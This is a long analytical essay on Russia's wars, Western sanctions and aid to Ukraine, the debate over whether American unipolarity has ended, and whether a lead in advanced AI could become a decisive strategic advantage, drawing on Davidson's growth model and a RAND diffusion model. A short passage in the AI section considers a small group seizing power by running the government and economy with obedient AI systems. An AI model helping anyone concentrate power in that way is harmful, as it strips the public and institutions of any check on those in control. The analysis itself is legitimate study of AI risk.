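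The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian banks, oil companies and arms makers. The IMF later estimated that the sanctions reduced Russia's annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points between 2014 and 2018, about a third as much as the fall in the oil price did.

Obama refused to send Ukraine weapons. He told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that the country would be "vulnerable to military domination by Russia no matter what we do" (quoted by Defense Priorities). His interviewer, Jeffrey Goldberg, explained that Obama saw Ukraine as a core interest for Russia but not for America, so Russia would always have "escalatory dominance" there, meaning that it could outdo any step Washington took (reprinted by homin.ca).

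In Brookings' *The Obama Doctrine and Ukraine* (2016), Steven Pifer and John Herbst, two former American ambassadors to Ukraine, disagreed with the White House and supported sending light anti-tank weapons to increase Russia's losses in any further attack. The White House feared that each step would lead to another until American paratroopers were in Donetsk, but Pifer and Herbst pointed out that Washington could decide where to stop.

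Russia's escalation in August 2014 supports Obama's argument, because it sent in regular troops as soon as the side it backed began to lose. But when the Trump administration supplied anti-tank missiles in 2018, Russia did not respond with a new offensive. It invaded four years later, and by then Ukraine had a much better army.

### Syria, 2015

Russia next intervened in Syria, far from its own borders. Obama had said in 2011 that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, should step down, but he did not use force to remove him. By the summer of 2015 Assad was losing a civil war. On 30 September Russia began bombing his opponents with a few dozen aircraft, while Iran and its allied militias supplied much of the infantry. Obama predicted a quagmire, but in December 2016 Assad's forces retook Aleppo, the largest city the rebels had held.

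A modest Russian force was enough to save Assad's government, which the United States wanted gone, because Washington did not want to fight Russia over Syria. Assad stayed in power as long as Russia and Iran could spare the forces to protect him. When rebels attacked again in November 2024, Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. Assad fell in less than two weeks.

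### The invasion of 2022 and Western aid

In December 2021, as its troops gathered around Ukraine, Russia demanded treaties that would bar new NATO members and remove the alliance's forces from countries that had joined after 1997. The United States offered talks on missiles but refused to bar new members. President Biden also ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, failed to take Kyiv, and withdrew from northern Ukraine within six weeks.

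This time the United States sent weapons. Bomprezzi, Cherepinskiy and colleagues, who track aid for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, put all governments' aid to Ukraine at €267 billion by the end of 2024. The United States gave €64 billion of military aid and Europe gave €62 billion. Europe gave more financial and humanitarian aid, €70 billion compared with €50 billion from the United States.

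American military aid averaged about €21 billion a year, less than 3 percent of what the United States spends on its own forces. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that much of the money went to American factories, some of which were replacing weapons the Pentagon had sent from its own stocks. With this help, Ukraine stopped a much larger army without any American unit having to fight.

Biden was slow to send Ukraine the more powerful weapons. He approved long-range rocket launchers in mid-2022, tanks in January 2023 and the transfer of allies' F-16 fighters that August. Russian officials repeatedly hinted at nuclear war, but Russia never used nuclear weapons. The available evidence does not show whether Biden's caution kept the risk low or the threats were bluffs.

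President Trump stopped new American aid to Ukraine in 2025. European military aid that year was 67 percent above its 2022–24 average, but total military aid was still 13 percent below its average for those years, according to the German science news service idw. In May and June 2026 European institutions allocated nearly €11 billion more through a new loan, but Europe still relied heavily on American weapons, according to idw's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026). Washington can therefore still limit what Ukraine receives, even though Europe pays for it.

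The United States has less power over what Europe sends Ukraine. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* (2026) reports that Trump called Putin a "friend" and demanded that European leaders stop arming Ukraine. But his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, urged them in early December to keep up their aid, according to unnamed NATO officials cited in a Wall Street Journal report that Hyatt (2026) summarizes in *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*.

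### Sanctions and the frozen reserves

Within days of the invasion, Western governments and Japan froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. The freeze depended on America's allies, because only about $5 billion of the frozen reserves was in the United States. About two thirds was in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks.

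The owners of the frozen Russian assets still cannot use them, but Western governments have not spent them. They have used the income from the assets to finance €45 billion in loans to Ukraine, according to the Kiel Institute. In December 2025 European leaders considered lending Ukraine the assets themselves. Belgium feared lawsuits, and the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

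In April 2022 the IMF expected the sanctions and the war to shrink Russia's economy by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by between 1 and 2 percent, and then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years. A comparison with the forecasts from before the invasion gives a rough measure of the damage:

1. The IMF had forecast growth of 2.8 percent for 2022 and 2.1 percent for 2023. With another 2 percent for 2024, output would have risen by about 7 percent in three years.
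2. Actual output also rose by about 7 percent (0.986 × 1.04 × 1.04 = 1.07).
3. Military spending rose from about 4 to about 7 percent of output. If output in 2021 was 100, output for all other purposes went from 96 to 107 × 0.93 = 99.5, a rise of less than 4 percent.

By 2024 the sanctions had not visibly reduced total output. Civilians were worse off than the forecast implied, but largely because the government was buying tanks and shells. Some industries suffered much more. Russian car production, for example, fell by about two thirds in 2022. Defense Priorities expects the sanctions to weaken Russia's ability to develop weapons in the long term, which is plausible for anything that needs advanced chips. Growth slowed to about 1 percent in 2025, after the central bank raised interest rates to 21 percent to control inflation.

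The sanctions did limited damage mainly because Russia kept selling oil. Western governments feared that prices would jump if Russian oil left the market, so they let Western shippers and insurers handle it as long as it sold for no more than $60 a barrel. Russia bought old tankers to avoid the limit and found new customers in Asia. In 2026, the war with Iran raised oil prices, which increased Russia's revenue.

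### The countries that stayed out

In March 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 141 to 5 to condemn the invasion. The 35 countries that abstained included China, India and South Africa, and hardly any government in Africa or Latin America imposed sanctions on Russia. India, which Washington had courted since the 1990s, bought little Russian oil before the war but within two years was getting more than a third of its oil imports from Russia. In August 2025 Trump put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because of these purchases. Six months earlier the United States had itself voted with Russia against a resolution blaming Moscow for the war.

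China's support has mattered most to Russia's war in Ukraine. The two countries' partnership had little substance around 2002, but their trade reached about $147 billion in 2021 and $245 billion in 2024. American officials said in 2024 that China supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics and nearly 70 percent of its machine tools, and that Russia used many of these to make weapons. They had not found China sending complete weapons on a large scale. North Korea sent shells and troops, and Iran supplied attack drones.

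The invasion strengthened NATO in Europe. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, after decades outside military alliances. Finland's membership more than doubled the length of NATO's land border with Russia.

### NATO enlargement or Russian ambition

Mearsheimer blamed the West for the Ukraine crisis in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014. He argued that no great power accepts a hostile alliance on its border, and that the United States would not tolerate a Chinese one in Canada or Mexico. In his account, NATO enlargement, the European Union's expansion and Western support for Ukrainian democrats threatened to turn Ukraine into a Western stronghold, and Russia acted to prevent that. He proposed making Ukraine neutral. He expected Russia to wreck the country rather than try to conquer it, and he compared conquest to swallowing a porcupine.

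Michael McFaul, the American ambassador in Moscow from 2012 to 2014, replied to Mearsheimer in the same journal. He pointed out that Russia had cooperated with Washington for much of the time since NATO began enlarging in 1999, and that President Dmitry Medvedev had attended a NATO summit as a guest in 2010. McFaul argued that Putin changed course after large protests against him in Moscow in 2011 and 2012, because he saw popular uprisings as a threat to his own rule and a successful democracy in Ukraine would set Russians a dangerous example. Other critics of Mearsheimer stress Putin's imperial aims. In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had also taken back Russian land.

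Mearsheimer's explanation implies that Russia would attack neighbours that move towards the Western alliance and leave neutral ones alone, while McFaul's implies that it would attack after democratic uprisings, whether or not NATO is involved.

| Case | Moving towards NATO? | Democratic uprising? | Russian attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2004–05 | Yes, under its new president | Yes | No |
| Georgia, 2008 | Yes, with a promise of membership | Yes, in 2003 | Yes |
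| Ukraine, 2014 | No, neutral by law | Yes | Yes |
| Armenia, 2018 | No, allied with Russia | Yes | No |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes, with growing military ties | No new one | Yes |
| Finland, 2022–23 | Yes, and joined | No, already democratic | No |

Neither Mearsheimer's prediction nor McFaul's fits every case. Ukraine was neutral in 2014, so Mearsheimer has to treat an agreement with the European Union as a step towards NATO. He also says Russia cannot accept a neighbour joining NATO, but Finland joined, and Russia moved troops away from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine. He can answer that Ukraine matters far more to Moscow than Finland does. Armenia is harder for McFaul to explain, because Russia did not stop protesters there from overthrowing a government friendly to Moscow, though they kept the alliance with Russia.

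Russia seems to have attacked former Soviet republics that were leaving its sphere of influence, however they were leaving, once its army was strong enough and as long as NATO was not bound to defend them. NATO's Bucharest promise of membership made Ukraine's departure look more dangerous to Moscow without making it riskier to stop. But the promise does not explain why Russia annexed four Ukrainian regions in September 2022, including territory it did not hold, since keeping Ukraine neutral did not require annexation. *Ukraine, NATO Enlargement, and the Geithner Doctrine* (Gaddy and Ickes, 2016) had already described the aims of Russia and the West as irreconcilable.

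### Who decides where the border runs

Russia held about 27 percent of Ukraine a month after its 2022 invasion, 17 to 18 percent a year later, and 19 to 20 percent in November 2026, according to *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (2026) from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. It had held about 7 percent since 2014. Russia took some 4,600 square kilometres in the year to February 2026, and at that pace it would need a century to take the rest.

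Since then the front has hardly moved. Russia gained under 20 square kilometres in November, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. Ukraine's general staff claimed that 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded that month, according to the Ukrainian news report *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (Факти ICTV, 2026). The general staff has reason to inflate this figure, but even half of it would mean about 1,700 casualties for each square kilometre gained.

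Russia has also lost most of the influence it once had over the rest of Ukraine. Obama told Goldberg that "real power means you can get what you want without having to exert violence", and that Russia had been more powerful when it could control a corrupt, nominally independent Ukraine.

The United States has not been able to decide who controls Crimea, as Bostrom's singleton could. It came closer to having that kind of power over Kuwait. After Russia annexed Crimea, the United States could do little more than withhold recognition and punish Russia economically. It also could not award Ukrainian land to Russia. When the Trump administration proposed in November 2025 that Ukraine give up the part of Donetsk region it still held, Ukraine refused.

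A year later Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, met Russian and Ukrainian negotiators in Abu Dhabi. Axadle's *Russia and Ukraine Report Progress in Peace Talks* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a large exchange of prisoners but not on territory. Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026) reports that Putin then told the envoys in the Kremlin that he would accept no demilitarised zone and no foreign peacekeepers. He recognised only "the state border", meaning the one Russia had drawn for itself in 2022.

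## Whether American unipolarity has ended

Officials in Washington, Moscow, Beijing and New Delhi now mostly say that the unipolar world is over. On 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump returned to office, his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told an interviewer that a single dominant power was "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War. He said the world was always going to have several great powers again, and "we face that now". *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes him in arguing that America is past its peak.

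The officials agree less than they seem to. Mohan (2026) argues in *The Multipolar Delusion* that China, Russia and many developing countries use multipolarity as a goal, to constrain the United States, whereas the Trump administration uses it as a reason to drop the duties of leadership while keeping the power. In his June 2026 *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Rubio (2026) called the United States "the most powerful country on Earth" and said that cooperating on questions of American interest was "not optional" for governments in the Western Hemisphere.

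Scholars disagree about whether American unipolarity has ended. Some think the United States is still the only pole, others count China as a second, and others count three or more. Still others think the world is moving towards an order that no small group of states will run. Much of this dispute is about what makes a state a pole, so it helps to apply each definition to the same figures.

| | United States | China | Russia | India | European Union |
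|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | 954 | 336 | 190 | 92 | about 460 |
| The same, as % of American | 100 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 48 |
| Output at market rates, % of American | 100 | 63 | 8 | 13 | 66 (2023) |
| Research spending, % of American | 100 | 96 | about 6 | about 10 | about 60 |
| Nuclear warheads | about 5,200 | about 600 | about 5,500 | about 180 | about 290 (France) |
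| Treaty allies | 31 in NATO, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia and others | North Korea | Belarus, North Korea and a few others | None | 23 of its 27 members are in NATO |

The military figures come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute's yearly count. The EU figure is SIPRI's $580 billion for Central and Western Europe, minus spending by Britain, Norway and Switzerland and a small allowance for Balkan states outside the union. The research figure for China is the OECD's for 2023. The other research figures are rough estimates based on the share of output that each economy spends on research.

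American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reports that SIPRI's Nan Tian expects the fall to be short-lived, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. China's spending, at 35 percent of the American total, is therefore probably catching up more slowly than that share suggests.

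### The case for one pole

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s had ended and called what remained "partial unipolarity". They set aside output and military budgets as measures of power suited to the mid-twentieth century, when a state with enough steel could copy its rival's weapons within a few years. Modern weapons take decades to master. They listed thirteen kinds of equipment that give the United States command of the sea, air and space, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport aircraft. China had less than a fifth of the American quantity in eight of the thirteen, and more than a third in only two.

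They also found that American firms took 53 percent of the profits in high-tech industries and Chinese firms 6 percent. In 2021 foreigners paid the United States $125 billion for the use of patents and other intellectual property, and paid China $12 billion. Finally, they argued that hardly any states were balancing against the United States, and that most real alliances tied smaller states to it.

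The military evidence for continued American dominance is strong for any war far from China. The profit figures are weaker evidence, because Chinese companies compete so hard with one another that their margins are thin, and a company can make good missiles or batteries without earning much. Royalties also lag behind research spending. According to *Bipolarity is Back*, by the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, China's research spending rose from 47 percent of the American level in 2010 to 84 percent in 2019.

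### The case for two

The Norwegian political scientist Tunsjø writes in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* that the gap between the United States and China has narrowed, while the gap between China and any third state has widened. In an interview with Kuo (2019), he said that China's economy was about ten times the size of Russia's and its military budget about four times. The military ratio has since fallen to 1.8, because Russia now spends 7.5 percent of its output on its forces. The ratio will probably rise again when the war in Ukraine ends.

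Tunsjø expects this bipolar system to be less stable than the Cold War. Both superpowers avoided fighting in central Europe because any battle there could have become a nuclear war. The United States and China would fight at sea, where leaders may believe they can keep a war small.

The most careful attempt to set a threshold is by Jennifer Lind, an American political scientist, in Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, summarises the method:

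1. She drew up a list of the great powers since 1820 that historians and political scientists broadly agree on.
2. She tested which measures reproduce the list. GDP did, and so did GDP multiplied by GDP per person, the index that Beckley uses. GDP per person alone did not.
3. The middle half of these great powers had 17 to 45 percent of the leader's GDP, and the median power had 27 percent. On the combined index they had between 8 and 28 percent, with a median of 15.
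4. She compared China with these ranges. It has 130 percent of American GDP at purchasing power parity and 36 percent on the index. The Soviet Union peaked at 44 and 16.

China falls short of the Soviet Union only in military spending. The Soviet Union matched the American military budget, but it spent as much as 14 percent of its economic output to do so, while China spends less than 2 percent.

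Lind's thresholds also suggest that unipolarity ended around 2010, when China passed her median, less than twenty years after the Soviet collapse. In 2001 China had 39 percent of American output and about 4.5 times as many people, which gives 0.39² / 4.5, or 3 percent on the index. By 2011 it had 90 percent of American output and 4.3 times as many people, which gives 19 percent.

Lind's thresholds exclude Russia and India less clearly. Russia has roughly 23 percent of American output at purchasing power parity and scores 13 percent on the index, inside both ranges but below both medians. India has more than half of American output by the same measure but scores between 7 and 8 percent on the index, just under the range. Lind adds that a real great power would have defeated Ukraine, but by that standard the United States would have stopped being a great power after Vietnam.

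### The case for three or more

Mearsheimer thinks the world became multipolar around 2017, with Russia as the third great power. In his theory, a great power needs enough conventional force to put up a serious fight against the strongest state, and a nuclear force that can survive an attack. Russia clearly has the nuclear force, but its ability to fight the United States without nuclear weapons is doubtful, since after more than four years of war it holds about a fifth of Ukraine, a much smaller country. His main evidence for the date was a statement by the first Trump administration, which does not show that Russia had grown stronger.

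Nuclear weapons alone do not make a state a pole. If they did, the unipolar moment would never have happened, because Russia kept thousands of warheads throughout the 1990s.

Brooks and Wohlforth's article drew several replies in *Foreign Affairs*. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, Shifrinson (2023) used the looser standard, which counts a state as a pole if it can make a good showing in war against leading states. China easily meets this standard, and he thinks India and Japan deserve more credit than their budgets suggest. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that the same standard would make Ukraine a pole, and would have made Britain and France poles in the early Cold War, which nearly everyone calls bipolar.

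Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, proposed the European Union as a pole. Spending figures since 2023 have strengthened her case, because EU members now spend more than China on their armed forces. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that no single body can command those forces. The EU column in the table combines figures for 27 separate governments.

Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, judges polarity by influence instead of resources. After Washington left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement, Japan led the remaining countries in concluding it without the United States. In the Carnegie Council's *Amoral American Power, with Professor Matias Spektor*, the Brazilian scholar says that most observers in his part of the world also see an increasingly multipolar system. Brooks and Wohlforth objected that small states have always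 had some influence, so every period in history would be multipolar by Kausikan's definition.

The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* argues from resources, which avoids this objection, and calls the system "unbalanced multipolarity". By Lind's figures, middle powers such as Brazil, India and Turkey produced about 15 percent of world output in 1990 and 30 percent in 2022. Their share of military spending also doubled, from 7 to 15 percent. Lind replies that no single one of them reaches her threshold.

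| What makes a state a pole | Who qualifies now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equality with the leader in arms, wealth and technology (Brooks and Wohlforth) | United States | Unipolar |
| Worldwide military reach, alliances and technological leadership together (Mohan) | United States | Unipolar |
| An economy and military budget typical of past great powers (Lind) | United States, China | Bipolar |
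| A good showing in war against leading states (Shifrinson) | United States, China, probably Russia, perhaps India and Japan | Bipolar or multipolar |
| Strong conventional forces and a survivable nuclear force (Mearsheimer) | United States, China, and Russia if its army counts as strong | Bipolar or multipolar |
| Control of an important resource or issue (Kausikan) | All five in the table and many others | Always multipolar |

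A useful definition of a pole must count two in the Cold War and one in the 1990s, since the terms "bipolar" and "unipolar" were made to describe those periods. Kausikan's definition does not meet this requirement. Mohan's fits the Soviet Union poorly, because the Soviet Union never led in most technologies. Lind's fits both periods, and under it there are two poles today, with the United States well ahead in military reach and allies.

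Not all Chinese scholars call the world bipolar. Wang Jisi, quoted in The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025), rejects the word because China has few allies and most countries want good relations with both China and the United States. He instead describes "two superpowers and many strong powers". His reasons concern alignment rather than the distribution of power, and the United States and the Soviet Union had the largest shares of world power before either had organised its bloc.

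### The case for a transition

In *Between Two Orders* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Kupchan focuses less on how many poles exist today than on the long-term shift in economic power. The United States and its democratic allies produced almost 70 percent of world output after the Cold War, and he expects the Western democracies to produce less than 40 percent by 2060. By then, China, India and Indonesia will probably be three of the four largest economies. He thinks the old order is dying and nobody has yet designed the next one. He wants Washington to help build an order in which democracies and autocracies tolerate each other.

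The direction of his forecast is more secure than its conclusion, because the Western share can fall for decades without producing a third pole. A large economy does not by itself give a country such as Indonesia a powerful navy, and the West was never a single state. Forecasts over 35 years have also done badly before, as the fear of Japan in 1990 shows. *Three Scenarios for a Post-Trump World* (Brands 2026) leaves open whether the outcome will be a new bipolar contest, a world of regional empires or general disorder.

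### American coercion in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on nearly every trading partner at once, so their responses can be compared. According to Mohan, the European Union gave in with little protest, citing its need for American help in Ukraine. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $300 billion. India refused many American demands but avoided a public quarrel. Only China retaliated, and its limits on rare earth exports led Washington to negotiate.

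Mohan takes this as proof that the world is still unipolar. He adds that nobody could stop the capture of Maduro, and that Russia and China let an American resolution on Gaza through the Security Council although they disliked it. But the tariff episode fits bipolarity better, because the United States pressed everyone and only China, which Lind counts as the second pole, could make it back down.

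The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* describes the same years as a period of decline. The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, while Iran spent $7.4 billion, less than 1 percent as much. Yet when the United States fought Iran in 2026, it did not change Iran's government, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. The war is good evidence that the United States cannot easily turn its power into control, but poor evidence of a recent decline, because it had the same trouble in Iraq when its lead was near its widest.

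Trump's demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, divides people in the same way. Mohan sees it as a sign of dominance, since Europe could do little about it. A commentary in the Kyiv Post concludes that threats against allies mean the end of both unipolarity and hegemony. By the usual definitions, it is right only about hegemony, because threatening an ally weakens the consent that leadership depends on but does not reduce American military power.

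The loss of its allies' consent could still weaken the United States in time. Canada has signed trade agreements with China and Indonesia. Allies also have less reason to accept American tariffs if they can defend themselves. NATO members have promised to raise defence spending to 5 percent of output by 2035, and many South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons.

### Structure or mistakes

In *The Self-Destruction of American Power*, the American journalist Zakaria (2019) wrote that American hegemony had died in the previous two years and that its end began in Iraq in 2003. He blamed much of this on Washington, which he said occupied Iraq with too few troops and destroyed the Iraqi state. He also said it enlarged NATO with little thought for Russia's concerns and never attempted anything like a Marshall Plan in Russia. Above all, he thought, Americans stopped paying attention to the rest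 of the world. NBC's foreign bureaus supplied 1,013 minutes of broadcasts in 1988 and 327 in 1996.

He compared the United States with Britain, which might have kept its influence for decades longer if it had quickly given its colonies the self-government they asked for in 1900. But he conceded that China's rise would have eroded any leading state's position, "no matter how skillful its diplomacy".

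Waltz and Layne, by contrast, expected unipolarity to bring about its own end. If they are right, the American lead should shrink under careful and careless presidents alike, and good policy should at most slow the decline. If Zakaria is right, American influence should fall after blunders and recover when Washington repairs the damage.

Structural causes explain most of the shrinking American lead. At purchasing power parity, China's economy gained on that of the United States under every president from Clinton to Biden, and the wars after 2001 cost too little to change that trend much. But much of the lost goodwill came from American mistakes. German opinion of the United States fell over Iraq and recovered soon after Obama took office.

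Kagan (2026) puts even more weight on choice, arguing in *America vs. the World* that the American-led order ended because the United States no longer wished to uphold it, not because it lacked the means. If so, a later president could restore at least part of it. Kausikan, by contrast, expects allies to stay close to Washington for now but to seek more autonomy in the long run, because American politics has become too unstable for them to rely on any one president's promises.

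## Whether a lead in advanced AI would fade or widen

The American lead over China shrank mostly because a poor country can grow fast by copying what rich ones already do. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect a lead in that technology to grow instead. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies with superior AI might achieve an "eternal 1991", in which they stay dominant permanently.

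By Bostrom's 2014 definition, an actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The United States did not have one in the 1990s, since Russia could still have destroyed it. But a small lead can become decisive if it keeps growing, so it matters whether diffusion, which eroded much of the American lead, would also erode a lead in AI.

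Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Amodei in their account of what they call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters reason as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. The speed of progress then depends on how good the best systems are, and no longer on how many human experts a company can hire.
3. The developer with the best systems improves them fastest, so its lead grows with each round.

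An *intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones.

### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson makes an economic version of the argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson, who calls his conclusions tentative, asks whether the leading country could win simply by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

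Growth has so far been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same fixed rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so an American economy eight times as large as Britain's would remain eight times as large.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI able to do any task that people can do. A country could then turn output into more labour by building more computers and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. The result would be *superexponential growth*, in which the growth rate itself rises over time. He illustrates it with the equation

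Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 1.0 and 0.8, and k is 0.05:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
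| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 19 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 | 100% | 17% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it must stop holding before then. In Davidson's argument, the economy would only have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. He thinks machines could eventually copy themselves within weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

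The equation also favours whichever economy is larger to begin with, which at purchasing power parity is China's, by about a third. The conclusion that the United States would pull away therefore depends on assuming that it would get the technology first and keep it to itself for a while.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Davidson first considers the objection that countries that trade freely grow together, so the relevant unit is a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's,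 it would go from a third of the rest of the world's output to 8/3 of it, or about 73 percent of the world total. But Britain started from a much smaller share and later lost its lead, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. They could form a bloc without waiting for AGI to enlarge the American share, but the allies would have to agree to join, and Washington imposed tariffs on nearly all of them in 2025.

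Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of the knowledge behind them. In Davidson's example, a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but the larger side is still larger and growing faster. If output soon doubled every year, the leader would make up the loss quickly. Instead of breaking off trade suddenly, it might be able to use the threat to win a favourable deal, or withdraw gradually. The example assumes that a break would hurt both sides about equally, but China's limits on rare earth exports in 2025 give reason to doubt that.

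The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is diffusion, and he lists many ways of copying AI:

- When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. The graph alone made similar systems easier to build.
- A company that sells access to its AI gives buyers a supply of its outputs, on which they can train their own models.
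- Spies and hackers can steal what companies do not sell.
- Anyone who gets hold of a chip or a robot can take it apart.

Ordinary business would spread the technology even without theft. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American systems would, for example, show German workers how to build better robots with German machines. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Whoever profited, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

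To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid many profitable sales, and Chinese AI companies might then take the customers. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this in normal times, but he can imagine two exceptions. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might agree to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending the existing controls on chip exports. Those controls leak even though only a few suppliers can make the chips, which supports his doubts.

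A bloc might also hesitate because its members fear being outgrown by one another. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country need not worry because its government can stop part of the economy from splitting off.

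He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He leaves open whether any country would make that effort.

A temporary lead could have lasting effects if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after others had copied all its technology. Whether a country could claim a larger share of that energy than its share of world output would depend on how much it gained by arriving first.

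Davidson also considers a single company, which could keep its knowledge to itself more easily than a country could. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He had estimated elsewhere that machinery would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that pace, the company would have to keep its monopoly for nine years to grow as much.

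### RAND's model of gaps that feed themselves

Davidson's equation leaves out diffusion. Sytsma (2026) adds it to the model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, and asks how strong diffusion must be to close a gap. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term does not imply that the leader can force other countries to obey.

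The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: in technology (x), in how widely each bloc uses AI (z), and in hardware such as chips and data centres (h). The gaps are in logarithms, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means a twofold lead. While there are enough chips and the leader's head start is over, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

- change in x = λₓx + βz
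- change in z = ρx + λ_z z

λₓ is negative if copying closes the technology gap, and a value of −0.14 closes half of it in five years. If λₓ is positive, the technology gap grows faster the larger it is, as in an intelligence explosion. λ_z plays the same role for the gap in use. The other two parameters link the gaps. β measures how much the data and experience from wider use improve the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use.

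The gaps widen without any intelligence explosion if β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z. Take λₓ = −0.15 and λ_z = −0.2, which makes the threshold 0.03:

1. With β = ρ = 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the gaps widen. The technology gap holds if 0.2z is at least 0.15x, so z has to be at least 0.75x. The gap in use holds if 0.2x is at least 0.2z, so z can be at most x. Any z between these values sustains both.
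2. With β = ρ = 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the gaps close. Now z would have to be at least 1.5x and at most 0.5x, which is impossible.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily bring dominance soon. In the first case, the logarithmic gaps eventually grow by 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, a twofold lead takes about 26 years to become fourfold.

When chips are scarce, the hardware gap limits use and replaces it in the loop. The gaps then widen if β × μ is greater than λₓ × (λ_h + μ), where μ measures how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap closes. Suppose β is still 0.2, λₓ is still −0.15 and λ_h is −0.2. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.0225, so the shortage of chips lets the follower catch up. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation, the left side is 0.02 and the right side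 is 0.015, so the leader pulls away.

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. In half of the runs investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half slowly. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's:

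| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

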